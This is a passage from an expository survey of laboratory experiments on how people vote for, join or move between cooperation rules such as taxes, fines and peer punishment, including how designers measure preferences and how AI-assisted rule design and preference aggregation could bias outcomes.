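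Against the high scorers, taking the tax and cooperating earned 8.0 points on average, while rejecting it and defecting earned 6.6. Against the low scorers, rejecting the tax and defecting earned more, at 8.4 points compared with 7.2. The payoffs imply that around 57 percent of the low scorers cooperated without the tax and 87 percent with it, a rise of only 30 percentage points. Rejecting the tax earned more against them because so many would cooperate with someone who was about to defect.

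People who did well on the test were more likely to choose the tax when facing a high scorer, but not when facing a low scorer. They seem to have been responding to the opponent, so the same person could make opposite choices without changing their view of taxes. To call a vote an error, a designer needs data on how the people who will live under the rule behave, because data from cleverer or more experienced players could make a sensible vote look like a mistake.

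### Changing the rule so that pessimists accept it

Ghidoni and colleagues varied the reform without manipulating voters' expectations. They kept the untaxed game as the status quo and tested three alternatives to it at a laboratory in Valencia, with 120 participants voting on each.

| Your choice | The other player's choice | Tax | Tax with prize and penalty | Prize and penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
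| Cooperate | Cooperate | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Votes for the reform** | | **27.5%** | **41.7%** | **70%** |

A player who cooperates when the other defects receives a prize, funded by the defector's penalty. A pessimist might plan to cooperate after the reform but expect the other player to defect. Under the plain tax, they expect 2 points, less than the 5 they get when both defect under the status quo. With the prize added they expect 7, and with the prize and penalty alone they expect 11. The prize therefore lets them vote for the reform without believing that it will change anyone else's behavior. Once the reform passes, cooperating is the better choice for everybody, so hardly anyone collects the prize.

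The votes fit this explanation. Under the plain tax, people were about 0.9 points less likely to vote against the reform for each extra percentage point of cooperation they expected from it. With the prize and penalty alone, this relationship almost disappeared.

Many voters also overestimated how much cooperation there would be if nothing changed, and the prize does less to offset that mistake. Someone who thinks half of the others will cooperate under the status quo expects to earn 8 points by defecting. They would earn between 7 and 8 under the tax with a prize, so they reject it. Removing the tax makes the reform more attractive to these voters, which may be why support rose to 70 percent. But Ghidoni and colleagues also raised the prize from 5 to 8 points in that version, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from each change.

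The plain tax had the same payoffs as the Harmony Game, yet it got 27.5 percent of the votes in Valencia and about 47 percent in the matching American treatment. Ghidoni and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the students, since Berkeley and Brown are much more selective than Valencia. Whatever the cause, a vote share from one population is a poor guide to how another will vote on the same rule.

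*Equilibrium Neglect and Political Feasibility* (Dreyfuss, 2026) applies a similar idea to charging drivers in congested cities. Survey respondents in six American metropolitan areas underestimated how much a charge would reduce traffic. Support rose when the proposal included compensation to be paid only if traffic stayed heavy, and it rose most among those who might receive the money.

### Respecting voters or exploiting their mistake

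Does a reform like this respect voters or take advantage of their mistake? The promise is at least honest, because cooperators would have received the prize if others had kept defecting. Deposit insurance similarly pays out if a bank fails, but also makes a run on the bank less likely. Voters also benefited from the reform, since two players earn 9 points each when both cooperate and 5 each when both defect.

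People also did not turn against the reform once they had tried it. Overall support for the prize and penalty hardly changed in a second vote five rounds later. Among people who first voted against it, those who then had to play under it were 51 percentage points less likely to reject it again than those who did not. This comparison involves few people, and their groups' votes helped decide which rule they played under, but it shows no sign that they felt cheated.

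On the other hand, a person who votes yes hoping for 11 points will get 9, and the designer knows this when writing the proposal. A designer could also use this technique to win votes for a harmful rule, by promising generous payments in situations that voters think are likely but that will almost never arise. This may not even be difficult, since half of the students who started in the Harmony Game voted to leave it and lost more than a point a round by doing so.

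A reasonable test is whether people would still vote for the rule if they had an accurate forecast. The prize and penalty easily pass this test for players who care about their earnings. But an AI system can design rules that win votes without applying the test. Unless somebody builds it in, the system may find the harmful version as readily as the helpful one.

### Measuring expectations as well as votes

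Applying the test requires asking voters what they expect, which takes a minute or two. The questions should cover every rule on the ballot, including the current one. In Valencia, nearly two-thirds of the people who voted for the status quo were both too pessimistic about the reform and too optimistic about the status quo. A question about the reform alone would have missed the second error.

Both teams asked participants for their predictions after the vote, so that the question couldn't influence how they voted, and before the result was announced, so that the result couldn't influence their predictions. They also asked about players in earlier sessions, because participants predicting their own group's behavior could have made their predictions come true by changing how they played.

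To reward honest answers, both teams used a method by the economist Edi Karni. Suppose a participant says there is a 60 percent chance that another player cooperated. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is below 60, the participant wins a prize only if the other player cooperated. If it is above 60, the participant enters a lottery for the same prize, with the number drawn as the percent chance of winning. Overstating the estimate can leave participants betting on the other player when the lottery has better odds, and understating it can put them in the lottery when the bet is better. An honest answer therefore gives the best chance of winning, even for people who dislike risk.

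Neither team asked people to predict their own behaviour. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated from the votes, with a wide margin of error, that about a third of people didn't foresee how their own behaviour would change. Ghidoni and colleagues tried to find such people by raising the payoff for mutual defection under the taxed prize reform to 5, so that the reform wouldn't hurt anyone who expected everyone to keep defecting. Opposition fell from 58 to 51 percent, which could be due to chance.

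Stated expectations are also too noisy to correct fully for beliefs. In the experiment with 192 students, each extra point of expected change was associated with a fall of only 0.3 points in the probability of voting against the tax. When Dal Bó and colleagues used only the differences in expectations created by the random information, the fall was 2.2 points. The larger figure may partly reflect people who were unusually easy to persuade. But if stated expectations understate the effect by even half, a designer who uses them to adjust votes will still mistake much of the effect of beliefs for a preference.

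It is therefore worth giving a randomly chosen half of the voters accurate figures on how people behave under each rule, and comparing their votes with those of the other half. Nobody has such figures for a new rule, so a trial may be needed to get them. If a trial is impossible, a designer can use a computer as the partner and tell voters exactly what it will do. If voters know that the computer will cooperate under the tax and defect without it, anyone who rejects the tax is giving up 3 points a round, and a wrong guess about other people can't be the reason.

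## Choosing the procedure: moving, voting and combining votes

People may choose differently under different procedures, even if they forecast each other's behaviour perfectly. Someone who would vote for a fine that binds everybody may refuse to join a scheme that fines only its members. Before counting choices, a designer therefore has to decide whom each choice will bind and who will share in the benefits.

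Dannenberg and Gallier sort the experiments by whether people choose by moving or by voting, and by whether the benefits of cooperation stay within a subgroup or reach the whole population.

| | Benefits stay in the subgroup | Benefits reach everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Each person moves or joins** | Example: clubs and volunteer teams. A choice of rule is also a choice of companions. | Example: a climate treaty. People can stay out and still benefit. |
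| **The whole group votes** | Example: a liability law that governs dealings between pairs of citizens. Voters have to predict how strangers will behave. | Example: a tax that pays for public infrastructure. The result binds its opponents too. |

### Moving picks the company as well as the rule

A cooperative player in the 2006 experiment may have moved to the sanctioning group because of the sanctions or because other cooperative people were there. Moving also shows only what people accept for themselves, not whether they want the rule for everybody.

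Outside the laboratory, people usually lose something by moving. In *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns*, Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia built such a loss into the game by giving everyone a better return from the shared fund in the group where they had started. Ten players started in two groups of five and played 30 rounds with 50 tokens each. One group had a formal sanction, with a fee of 15 tokens a round and a fine of 80 percent of whatever a player kept, and the other had none. In one version players could only move between the groups, while in the other they could also vote, every five rounds, on the rule for the group they were in.

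A player whose home group has no sanctions and no contributions earns 50 tokens a round. Moving to a sanctioning group of five or more, where everybody contributes fully, raises this to 80. With the same sanctions at home, the player would earn 97.5. When players could only move, less than 73 percent of them were in their home group in an average round, compared with 83 percent when they could also vote. Some of the players who moved when they couldn't vote had apparently wanted the other group's rule and would rather have had it at home. If living away had cost another 30 tokens a round, they would have gained nothing by moving, and counting moves would not have shown that they wanted the rule.

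Letting people both move and vote creates a different difficulty. Players tended to return to their home group to vote and could leave again at the end of the round, so the voters were not quite the same people who then lived under the result.

The chance to move also changes how people vote. In *Voting on Sanctioning Institutions in Open and Closed Communities* (Cobo-Reyes, Katz and colleagues, 2019), 200 people played five rounds with peer punishment and then voted every five rounds on whether to keep it or switch to an automatic fine. Peer punishment got 57.2 percent of the votes when groups were closed and 46.4 percent when members could move.

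These averages combine two opposite shifts. In groups that had contributed a lot in the first five rounds, 84 percent voted for peer punishment in the last three ballots when groups were closed, against 54 percent when they were open. In groups that had started badly, 33 percent voted for it when groups were closed and 46 percent when they were open. A likely reason for the first shift is that newcomers can upset a group that has learned to cooperate, while an automatic fine works on strangers straight away. A designer who polls a stable team and applies the result to a forum that anyone can join may therefore pick a rule the forum's members don't want.

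### Joining when outsiders benefit anyway

When the benefits reach everyone, a voluntary scheme gives each person a reason to stay out. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied this in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. Each round had three stages:

1. Players said whether they were willing to join an organisation that punishes any member who doesn't contribute everything.
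2. They learned how many others were willing. The organisation formed only if all the willing players then agreed to it, and they shared its cost.
3. All four played the public goods game. Outsiders could keep their tokens without punishment.

In the earlier four-player game, a token in the fund pays 0.4 to each player. If the organisation costs nothing to run, three members would earn 24 tokens each, more than the 20 they would get without it, so three selfish members should go ahead. If one of them dropped out, the other two would earn only 16 each and would not go ahead, so each of the three has a reason to stay. The fourth player has no reason to join, because they would earn 32 by joining and 44 by staying out. The theory therefore predicts exactly three members, or two if a token pays 0.65 to each player.

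In the experiment, about 75 percent of the organisations that formed included all four players. When everyone was willing to join, groups went ahead with an organisation 69 percent of the time with the lower return and 91 percent with the higher one. When one or two players stayed out, the rates fell below 23 percent with the lower return and below 38 percent with the higher one. Many players gave up money rather than let somebody free ride on them.

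The journal version, *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), emphasises fairness as a reason for refusing. Players could also have refused to make the outsider join next time, since the groups stayed together. But that tactic becomes less useful as the last round approaches, and Dannenberg and Gallier report that players became more likely over time to reject profitable organisations with missing members, which fits fairness better.

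Neither refusing to join the organisation nor voting it down shows that a player dislikes sanctions. An outsider may badly want the organisation to exist and hope that others will form it. A member who votes it down may object only because some players have not joined. Across the experiments of this kind that Dannenberg and Gallier review, 51 percent of players opted in at the first opportunity and 49 percent at the last, but those who stayed out did not necessarily oppose the rule.

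A minimum membership can remove the temptation to stay out. In a ten-player experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, 73 percent joined at first when six members were enough, and 98 percent joined when the scheme needed all ten. But requiring everyone to join also gives each person a veto. When Gerber and colleagues required all four members of a group to join, the institution formed in 41 percent of first rounds, compared with 63 percent when three were enough.

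### Voting binds people who disagree

A rule chosen by vote applies to everyone in the group, so a person can vote for sanctions without fearing that others will stay out. The vote shows which rule people want for the whole group, including the members they expect to misbehave.

In *Choosing the carrot or the stick?* (Sutter, Haigner and Kocher, 2008), groups of four chose between no sanctions, peer punishment and peer rewards before playing ten rounds. Members paid a small fee to vote and could abstain, but the result bound everyone. Those who voted had to keep voting until they all agreed. In one version, each token spent on punishing or rewarding changed the other player's earnings by one token, and in another by three.

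With the weaker version, 62 percent of groups chose no sanctions, 25 percent chose rewards and 13 percent chose punishment. They contributed 27, 43 and 81 percent of the endowment, respectively. Before subtracting the cost of punishing, each player earned about 23, 25 and 30 tokens per round. The least popular rule therefore had the best results, although the evidence for this is thin. The percentages choosing each rule match five, two and one groups out of eight, so the 81 percent may describe only one or two groups, which had chosen punishment themselves. With the stronger version, 85 percent of groups chose rewards, 15 percent chose no sanctions, and none chose punishment.

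These results differ greatly from the 93 percent under sanctions at the end of the 2006 experiment, but Sutter's groups chose before they had played, and at that stage most players in 2006 avoided sanctions too. The 13 percent is also a share of groups rather than individuals, so it wouldn't show whether two members had wanted punishment but given in to the third. The fee makes the votes harder to interpret, because people may abstain when they don't care or when they hope somebody else will pay to vote the same way.

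Markussen and colleagues had groups vote on only two rules at a time and varied the cost and size of the fine. The table, from figures in Dannenberg and Gallier's survey, gives the share of groups that chose each rule over no sanctions.

| Rule | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment (range over four versions) | 14–25% | 50–67% |
| Deterrent fine, cheap to run | 71% | 86% |
| Non-deterrent fine, cheap to run | 58% | 43% |
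| Deterrent fine, expensive to run | 17% | 33% |

When Markussen and colleagues raised the running cost of the same deterrent fine, initial support fell from 71 to 17 percent. Voters had good reason to object, since the expensive fine raised contributions but left earnings about the same as without it. They disliked the running cost rather than the fine itself, but a study that tested only the expensive version might have concluded that people dislike fines. This is a reason to ask people about a rule at several prices.

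### When people gain by hiding their preference

Markussen and colleagues used pairs of rules to avoid strategic voting, which means voting for something other than your real favourite to get a better result. Imagine nine people choosing between no sanctions, peer punishment and a fine:

- Four want no sanctions most, then peer punishment, then the fine.
- Three want the fine most, then peer punishment, then no sanctions.
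- Two want peer punishment most, then the fine, then no sanctions.

If everyone votes for their favourite and the option with the most votes wins, no sanctions wins with four votes. The two supporters of peer punishment can prevent this by voting for the fine, which then wins by five to four. Peer punishment then receives no votes, even though it would beat no sanctions by five to four and the fine by six to three in direct votes.

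With only two options and one secret ballot, nobody can get a better result by voting for the option they like less. People can gain by doing so if the winner then faces a third rule, because those who prefer the third rule can vote for whichever option it is more likely to beat. One remedy is to collect votes on every pair first, then draw one pair at random and put its winner into effect.

Unanimity gives more room for strategy. With a single vote, a person who prefers the new rule to the current one has no reason to refuse it. But if the group keeps voting until everyone agrees, as in Sutter's experiment, members can gain by holding out for a rule they like better, so the outcome depends partly on how patient they are.

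Drawing one voter at random and applying that person's choice removes the incentive to vote strategically, even with many options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model in which an AI system must act on the conflicting preferences of many people. A ballot affects the outcome only if it is drawn, and the voter then gets the option they named, so they have no reason to name anything but their favorite.

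A random draw also makes each vote more likely to decide the result. Suppose 101 people vote and each of the other 100 has a 70 percent chance of voting yes. Your vote has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of breaking a tie under majority rule, but a 1 in 101 chance of deciding the result with a random draw. Kocher and colleagues used this kind of draw for a vote on minimum contributions, and Dal Bó and colleagues used one in some of their groups.

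The guarantee assumes that votes affect only which rule applies. If players see the tally before they play, someone might vote for a fine just to look cooperative and encourage others to contribute. Keeping the votes secret until the game is over removes this incentive. A draw may be a good way to measure preferences but a bad way to govern, since it can impose a rule that nearly everyone opposes. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) point out in *Axiomatic Choice* that people care about how a decision gets made as well as about the result.

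A designer can also implement rules in proportion to their votes. Giving a rule with 60 percent of the votes a 60 percent chance is the same as picking a voter at random and using their choice. Mixing the rules themselves is different. Wojtowicz and colleagues show in their model that averaging people's votes has the same expected effect as a random draw, but they assume that effects on welfare add up linearly, and those of sanctions often don't. In the game with the deterrent fine of 0.8 per token kept, 60 percent of the fine is 0.48, which is below the 0.6 needed to make contributing worthwhile. The compromise could therefore impose the cost of a fine on voters but produce little of the cooperation.

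Averaging also encourages people to exaggerate. Suppose three people each propose a fine and the group adopts the average. Two propose 0.8 and the third wants 0.5. If the third person answers honestly, the fine is 0.7, but if they answer 0, it is 0.53. Using the median removes this incentive, because the fine is 0.8 whether the third person says 0.5 or 0.

### Who supports sanctions and who loses the vote

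Cooperative people were more likely to support the institution in ten of the experiments that Dannenberg and Gallier review. People who expect others to behave well under the rule or badly without it also tend to support it, as do people who have seen cooperation fail. Players who have been punished sometimes turn against punishment. Other traits predict support much less well. Test scores correlate with support in some experiments but not in others. In one experiment men were keener than women on a non-deterrent fine, and in another women were keener than men on a minimum contribution.

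A vote will overstate the wider population's support for sanctions if the voters are unusually cooperative volunteers or if cooperation in their group has just collapsed. Researchers can check for both by recording how much each voter contributed before the vote.

It also helps to look at who loses the vote. An outvoted free rider loses an advantage that came at other people's expense, and that isn't much of a reason to drop the rule. But a fine on every token kept would also hurt someone who needed those tokens. Most of these experiments can't reveal that problem because all participants get the same endowment.

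Majorities can also write rules that favour themselves. In an experiment by Walker and colleagues, players voted on proposals for how much each person could take from a shared resource that overuse would spoil. Under majority voting, a selfish proposer needs to offer something only to enough people to win. But 58 percent of the proposals that passed gave everyone the same amount. Equal shares may be an easy compromise only when people are alike. Margreiter and colleagues found that groups agreed on a proposal 61 percent of the time when members had equal costs and 32 percent when they didn't.

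People may also resist an unequal rule after it passes. Sutter and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann had groups vote on minimum contributions that were higher for some members, and about 80 percent of groups accepted them. On a scale where 0 is what a selfish player would give and 100 is best for the group, the contributions of members with the higher minimum were at 0 when their group had voted for the rule and 24 when the experimenters had imposed it.

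Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group that makes up a share $s$ of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer the same set of alternatives, which must make up more than $1 - s$ of the options. Suppose each of the nine people above finds their last choice unacceptable. The four who put the fine last are 44 percent of the voters, so they can block it if they all prefer the same alternatives and these make up more than 56 percent of the options. They all prefer the other two of the three options, so they can block the fine. The other five put "no sanctions" last and can block it in the same way, which leaves peer punishment.

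This protects people who share a strong objection, but it could let a bloc of free riders veto an effective fine. Dong and colleagues recommend a version in which widely approved options are harder to block. That would help against a small bloc, but it would treat objections the same whether they came from hardship or from wanting to free ride.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest setting a floor under each person's welfare, then choosing the result that is best for the group among those that keep everyone at or above the floor. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Without a floor, some people ended up worse off than if the system had picked answers at random. The floor prevented this but lowered average welfare somewhat. To do the same for rules, a designer would need to know how much each person stands to gain or lose, and can't learn that from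 a vote.

### Combining votes over many rules

An AI system can draft hundreds of rules, far more than people can compare in full. Chatbot developers usually collect many comparisons between two options and fit a score to each option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under ideal conditions, this ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting method. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third.

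In the nine-person example, peer punishment gets 11 points and the other two options get 8 each. Adding two near-copies of the fine, which everyone ranks just below the original, raises the value of a first choice to four points. The fine then beats peer punishment by 26 to 23, although nobody has changed their ranking of the original three options. The copies also weaken the minority veto. The four opponents of the fine now prefer only two of the five options to it, and 40 percent is not enough to block it.

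A system that generates many versions of one idea could therefore bias the result without anybody intending it. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours. Someone still has to decide which options count as close, and similar wording is a poor guide for rules. Fines of 0.59 and 0.61 per token are almost identical, but in the four-player game only the 0.61 fine makes contributing profitable.

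Comparisons can also form a cycle, with one majority preferring A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. No rule then beats both of the others, so the winner depends on the method of counting. Halpern and colleagues discuss choosing by a lottery whose odds are set so that, on average, no alternative has majority support against it. If people must live under the rule for years, it may be better to tell them about the cycle and let them discuss it.

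An even split is also ambiguous. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that hardly cares looks the same as one divided into two strongly opposed halves. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart under fairly mild assumptions. Asking each participant about two pairs of rules is therefore an easy improvement, although the strength of preference it reveals will still partly reflect their beliefs about what other people will do.

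| Purpose | Procedure | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether people would live under a rule when they can leave | Migration | Who is in each group, and what moving costs |
| Find out whether people would join a scheme that also benefits outsiders | Voluntary joining, with and without a minimum membership | Whether those who refuse object to the rule or to free riders |
| Compare individual preferences between rules | Secret votes on pairs, with a randomly drawn voter deciding | Expectations under both rules |
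| Predict whether a group will adopt a rule | A binding ballot under the group's real voting procedure | Individual votes, abstentions and whether members can leave |
| Choose among many proposed rules | Several comparisons per person, after grouping near-copies | Circular majorities, and options that a minority finds unacceptable |

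## Giving people experience before they choose

People voting on a new rule usually have little idea how it will turn out. Dannenberg and Gallier found that the share of people or groups adopting an institution at the first opportunity often fell between one-third and two-thirds, and in many experiments it was so close to half that the choices could have been random. Letting people try the rules first, or see how they worked for others, should lead to better-informed choices. In most experiments it also increases support for sanctions, but in one of the most direct tests people tried both institutions and then rejected sanctions by a wide margin.

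### First choices and last choices

Dannenberg and Gallier averaged the first and last choices across experiments of each kind.

| How people chose | Who benefits from cooperation | Chose the institution at first | Chose it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person moved between groups | The subgroup | 43% | 84% |
| The group voted | Everyone | 48% | 66% |
| Each person joined or stayed out | Everyone, including outsiders | 51% | 49% |

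People who could move usually saw the results of both groups, so they could learn about an institution without joining it. But the 84 percent also includes people who followed the cooperators. By the last round, cooperation had fallen to 10 percent outside the institutions and risen to 82 percent inside them.

The voting figures count groups, not individuals, so a modest change of opinion can look large. In groups of five people who vote independently, a rise in individual support from 49 to 59 percent increases the share of groups with a majority in favour from 48 to 66 percent. Only about half of these experiments let groups choose more than once. Most of the increase came from rules that had no running cost and removed the incentive to free ride. For example, Dannenberg and colleagues let groups adopt a rule allowing members to vote to exclude someone. Adoption rose from 30 to 96 percent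 of groups when the rule was free, and from 4 to 52 percent when it had a fixed cost.

The flat result in the last row doesn't mean people ignored their experience. In many of those experiments, the rules set members' contributions, and sometimes outsiders' contributions too, so there was little to learn about how people would behave. Staying out while others joined was also just as profitable at the end as at the beginning.

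As in the 2006 experiment, the groups changed at the same time as what people knew, so isolating the effect of experience requires comparing people who had it with similar people who did not.

### Repeated votes only teach people about rules they adopt

The simplest way to give people experience is to let them vote several times. Arhan Ertan, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let groups vote on whether members could punish people who contributed less than the group average, about the average, or more. In one version, players first tried three rounds without punishment and three with unrestricted punishment. In the other, they voted before playing. According to Dannenberg and Gallier, 50 percent of groups in one version and 65 percent in the other banned all punishment at first. By the end, 85 and 90 percent allowed punishment of below-average contributors.

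These groups adopted a rule that protected high contributors, so they had not accepted ordinary peer punishment. *Endogenous Choice of Institutional Punishment Mechanisms to Promote Social Cooperation* (Botelho, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment by Charles Noussair and Fangfang Tan in which no group ever voted for unrestricted punishment. Experience may lead people to want a different version of a rule, which they can't express in a yes-or-no vote.

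A group that keeps voting against a rule also learns nothing about how it works. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) had groups of five choose between an ordinary cooperation game and a new rule under which only contributors benefited from contributions. The new rule also cost each contributor 2 tokens. The table shows what a player earned in a round, depending on how many of the other four contributed.

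| | 0 others | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game, contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Ordinary game, don't contribute | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| New rule, contribute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| New rule, don't contribute | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the ordinary game, a player always earns 3 tokens more by not contributing. Under the new rule, a player earns more by contributing if at least three others also contribute. A group can earn at most 8 tokens per player instead of 10, but nobody gains by free riding once everyone contributes.

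Groups voted four times and played five rounds after each vote. All 20 started with the ordinary game, and ten never left it. Average contributions in that game fell from 39 percent in the first five rounds to 10 percent in the last five, when players earned about 5.5 tokens a round. Barrett and Dannenberg can't rule out that those ten groups would also have failed under the new rule, but every group that voted for it ended up contributing fully.

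Without the cost of 2 tokens, 11 of 20 groups chose the new rule at the first vote, and all 20 chose it from the second vote on. The cost seems to have kept people from trying the rule, and their early experience of the ordinary game gave them little reason to change their minds. In the first round of that game, 62 percent contributed and players earned about 8.1 tokens each, slightly more than the new rule could ever pay.

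Some players blamed their companions when cooperation later collapsed. One still recommended the ordinary game to future players and wished them "a more cooperative group than the one I had". Groups that cooperated better in the ordinary game were also slower to leave it, even though it was the worse game.

Barrett and Dannenberg then had another 20 groups play a trial of five rounds of each game before their first vote. Fifteen of these groups chose the new rule at least once in their first two votes, compared with two of the 20 groups that had no trial. The five groups that never chose it had all failed to coordinate on contributing during the trial.

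Those five groups may have rejected a rule that would have worked for them. In the groups that chose the new rule, members could see who had voted for it, and a vote for it showed fairly clearly that the voter meant to contribute. Nobody could send that signal during a compulsory trial, so a trial can make a rule look worse than it would be if people adopted it themselves.

### Showing people how others got on

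Showing people a report on earlier players is easier than letting them try the rules themselves. Gürerk (2013), in *Social learning increases the acceptance and the efficiency of punishment institutions*, showed newcomers the main results of an identical earlier experiment, in which players could move between a group with punishment and one without. In the first round, 54 percent of the newcomers joined the punishment group, compared with 31 percent of players who had no report. Within that group, players who had seen the report also contributed more of their tokens, 80 percent compared with 65 percent.

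By the last round, almost everyone in both versions had joined the punishment group and was contributing everything. The report therefore led people to the same outcome sooner. It also saved them money, because earnings in the punishment group rose faster at the beginning.

But people can learn from such a report what is popular as well as what works, and popularity alone can change votes. Dupoux and Ouvrard (2024), in *Harnessing social information to improve public support for Pigouvian taxes*, told some participants that 18 of the 20 people in an earlier session thought voting for a tax was the right thing to do. This message increased support for the tax, although it contained no information about how well the tax worked.

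The information was true but unrepresentative, because Dupoux and Ouvrard had picked the session with the most favourable opinions. That was a reasonable way to test whether favourable opinions win votes. A designer trying to find out what people want should report how all earlier groups behaved and what they earned, but not how they voted.

### Trying taxes and tolls

In Dupoux and Ouvrard's experiment, each of five buyers could purchase up to eight units of a good, and every unit purchased reduced each other buyer's earnings by 3 tokens. Without a tax, buyers who care only about their own earnings should buy six units each and earn 55 tokens. With a tax of 12 tokens per unit, and the revenue shared equally, they should buy four units each and earn 70.

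The players had seven rounds without the tax, voted, played seven more rounds under the majority's choice, and voted again. Those who had experienced the tax were more likely to support it. Experience may not be the reason, because votes decided which groups got the tax, and people in those groups may have liked it from the start.

Todd Cherry, Steffen Kallbekken and Stephan Kroll had already found in 2014 that people who had experienced such a tax were more inclined to vote for it, but the added support did not extend to an equivalent scheme they hadn't tried. People seem to have become comfortable with one tax without accepting the principle behind it. If that is typical, a designer can't test one rule and assume the results apply to similar rules, even ones with the same incentives.

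More support for a rule is not always the right measure of learning. In *Learning to accept welfare-enhancing policies*, Janusch, Kroll and colleagues (2020) had six players choose between two routes that could become congested, and held referendums on a toll before, during and after the players experienced it. Because the players differed, the toll did not affect them all alike. At first some voted against their own financial interest, but after the trial most voted in line with it. Their worldviews still helped predict how they voted and when they changed their minds.

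Stockholm tried the same thing with real drivers in 2006, when it began a trial of a charge for driving into the city centre at rush hour. Most residents were hesitant at first, but within a few months they had noticed less noise, less pollution and fewer accidents. In the referendum that followed, a majority voted to make the charge permanent.

The Stockholm trial shows that people can come to support an unpopular rule after living with it, under conditions far more realistic than those in a laboratory. It doesn't show how much of the change came from personal experience, because the whole city had the trial at once and residents were also exposed to months of news and campaigning.

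### People who tried punishment and rejected it

Botelho and colleagues had 180 students in Florida play ten rounds with peer punishment and ten without. The students played in pairs and changed partners every round, and in some sessions nobody met the same person twice. Everyone then voted on the rule for one last round, with ten times the usual stakes. Seventy-eight percent voted against punishment, including all 26 students in one session. A majority voted for it in only one of the 13 sessions.

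Punishment raised average contributions from 5.5 to 7.4 of the 20 tokens. But students who had earned more without punishment were 64 percentage points more likely to vote against it, while their partners' contributions had no clear effect on their votes. These students apparently didn't want more cooperation if it left them with less money.

The results of individual sessions support this. In the four sessions where average earnings were higher with punishment, 44 percent of students voted for it, compared with 13 percent in the seven sessions where average earnings were lower with it. So the students gave the evidence some weight, although most voted against punishment even in the four sessions where average earnings were higher with it. Risk may be part of the reason. In one of those four sessions, and in another where average earnings were the same under both rules, earnings varied more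 with punishment, and Botelho and colleagues suggest that students wanted to avoid this risk.

The students' experience differed from that of the players in 2006, most of whom ended up under sanctions, in several ways that probably mattered:

- **Early losses.** In the sessions that began with punishment, earnings dropped sharply in the first round because students punished so heavily. One asked the experimenter privately whether they would receive the earnings they took away from somebody else.
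- **Company.** The students had to play with whoever the computer assigned to them. The first players under sanctions in 2006 had chosen to be there, and many of them were keen to cooperate.
- **What the vote was for.** The students voted on a single round. Players in 2006 had up to 30 rounds in which the early discipline could pay off.

Before voting, the students also saw a summary of their earnings in every round. Suppose that $d_t$ is how much more a person earns in round $t$ with punishment than without it. After a trial of $T$ rounds, the summary tells the voter about

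$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t,$$

but if the vote decides the rule for the next $H$ rounds, what matters to their earnings is

$$\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} d_t.$$

Punishment can lower earnings over a whole trial but raise them by the end if people punish a lot at the start and hardly at all later. Botelho and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed Fehr and Gächter's data on groups with changing members. Punishment raised earnings in the last round or two, but over all ten rounds it lowered them by 17 percent when the rounds with punishment came first and by 12.5 percent when they came second. Someone would therefore reject punishment if they judged it by the whole trial but accept it if they looked only at the end.

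In the second of those cases, players earned an average of 22.7 units a round without punishment and 18.9 with it, a loss of about 39 units over ten rounds. If punishment raised earnings by 3 units in every later round, players would need 13 more rounds to recover the loss. A ten-round trial would make the rule look bad even though players would eventually profit from it.

This doesn't explain the whole vote, though. In one of the Florida sessions, students earned 85 to 90 cents a round with punishment, even after the disastrous first round, and just over a dollar without it. They had good reason to vote against punishment, and nothing in the results suggests that a few more rounds would have changed that. Contributions in these sessions generally fell over time even with punishment.

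Start-up losses also matter if they will happen again. A stable team may have them only once, while its members learn the rule, so the later rounds of a trial are the better guide. A forum that constantly gains new members may keep having these losses as people learn the rule, so the early rounds should count too.

### Can a designer choose a flattering trial?

A designer who wants a particular result can get a long way by choosing the trial. In Botelho and colleagues' experiment, students who tried punishment second were 22 percentage points more likely to vote against it than those who tried it first. Contributions usually decline as people play, so the rule that comes second may get the blame for a decline that was already under way. (Barrett and Dannenberg found no clear effect of order, but with only 20 groups they could easily have missed one.)

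The designer could also time the end of the trial to favor one rule, without telling players anything false. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's ordinary game would have had little reason to want the new rule after one round, but had good reason to want it after 20. It is therefore best for someone with no stake in the outcome to set the trial's length and order before anyone sees the results.

Another worry is that trials change what people want as well as what they know. Someone who supports a toll after six months may have learned that it reduces traffic, or they may have got used to paying it or moved closer to work because of it. Either explanation would fit the finding that support did not carry over to an equivalent tax.

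Familiarity with a rule isn't always enough to make people support it, as the votes to leave the Harmony Game showed. But five laboratory rounds are much too short for people to reorganise their lives around a rule, so this result is weak evidence about how familiarity affects support for a toll or a workplace policy.

A designer can partly separate the two explanations by assigning people at random to three groups. One group tries the rule, another gets a full report of what happened in that trial, and the third gets neither. If the report changes votes as much as the trial does, information is probably enough to explain the change. If the trial has a much larger effect, people may have come to like the rule, or they may trust what they have seen more than what they read. Asking all three groups to forecast other people's behaviour helps to distinguish these two possibilities.

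If people's tastes do change, their later support for a rule is a poor argument that they agreed to its introduction, since they would come to support almost any rule they got used to.

### Feedback after seeing the consequences

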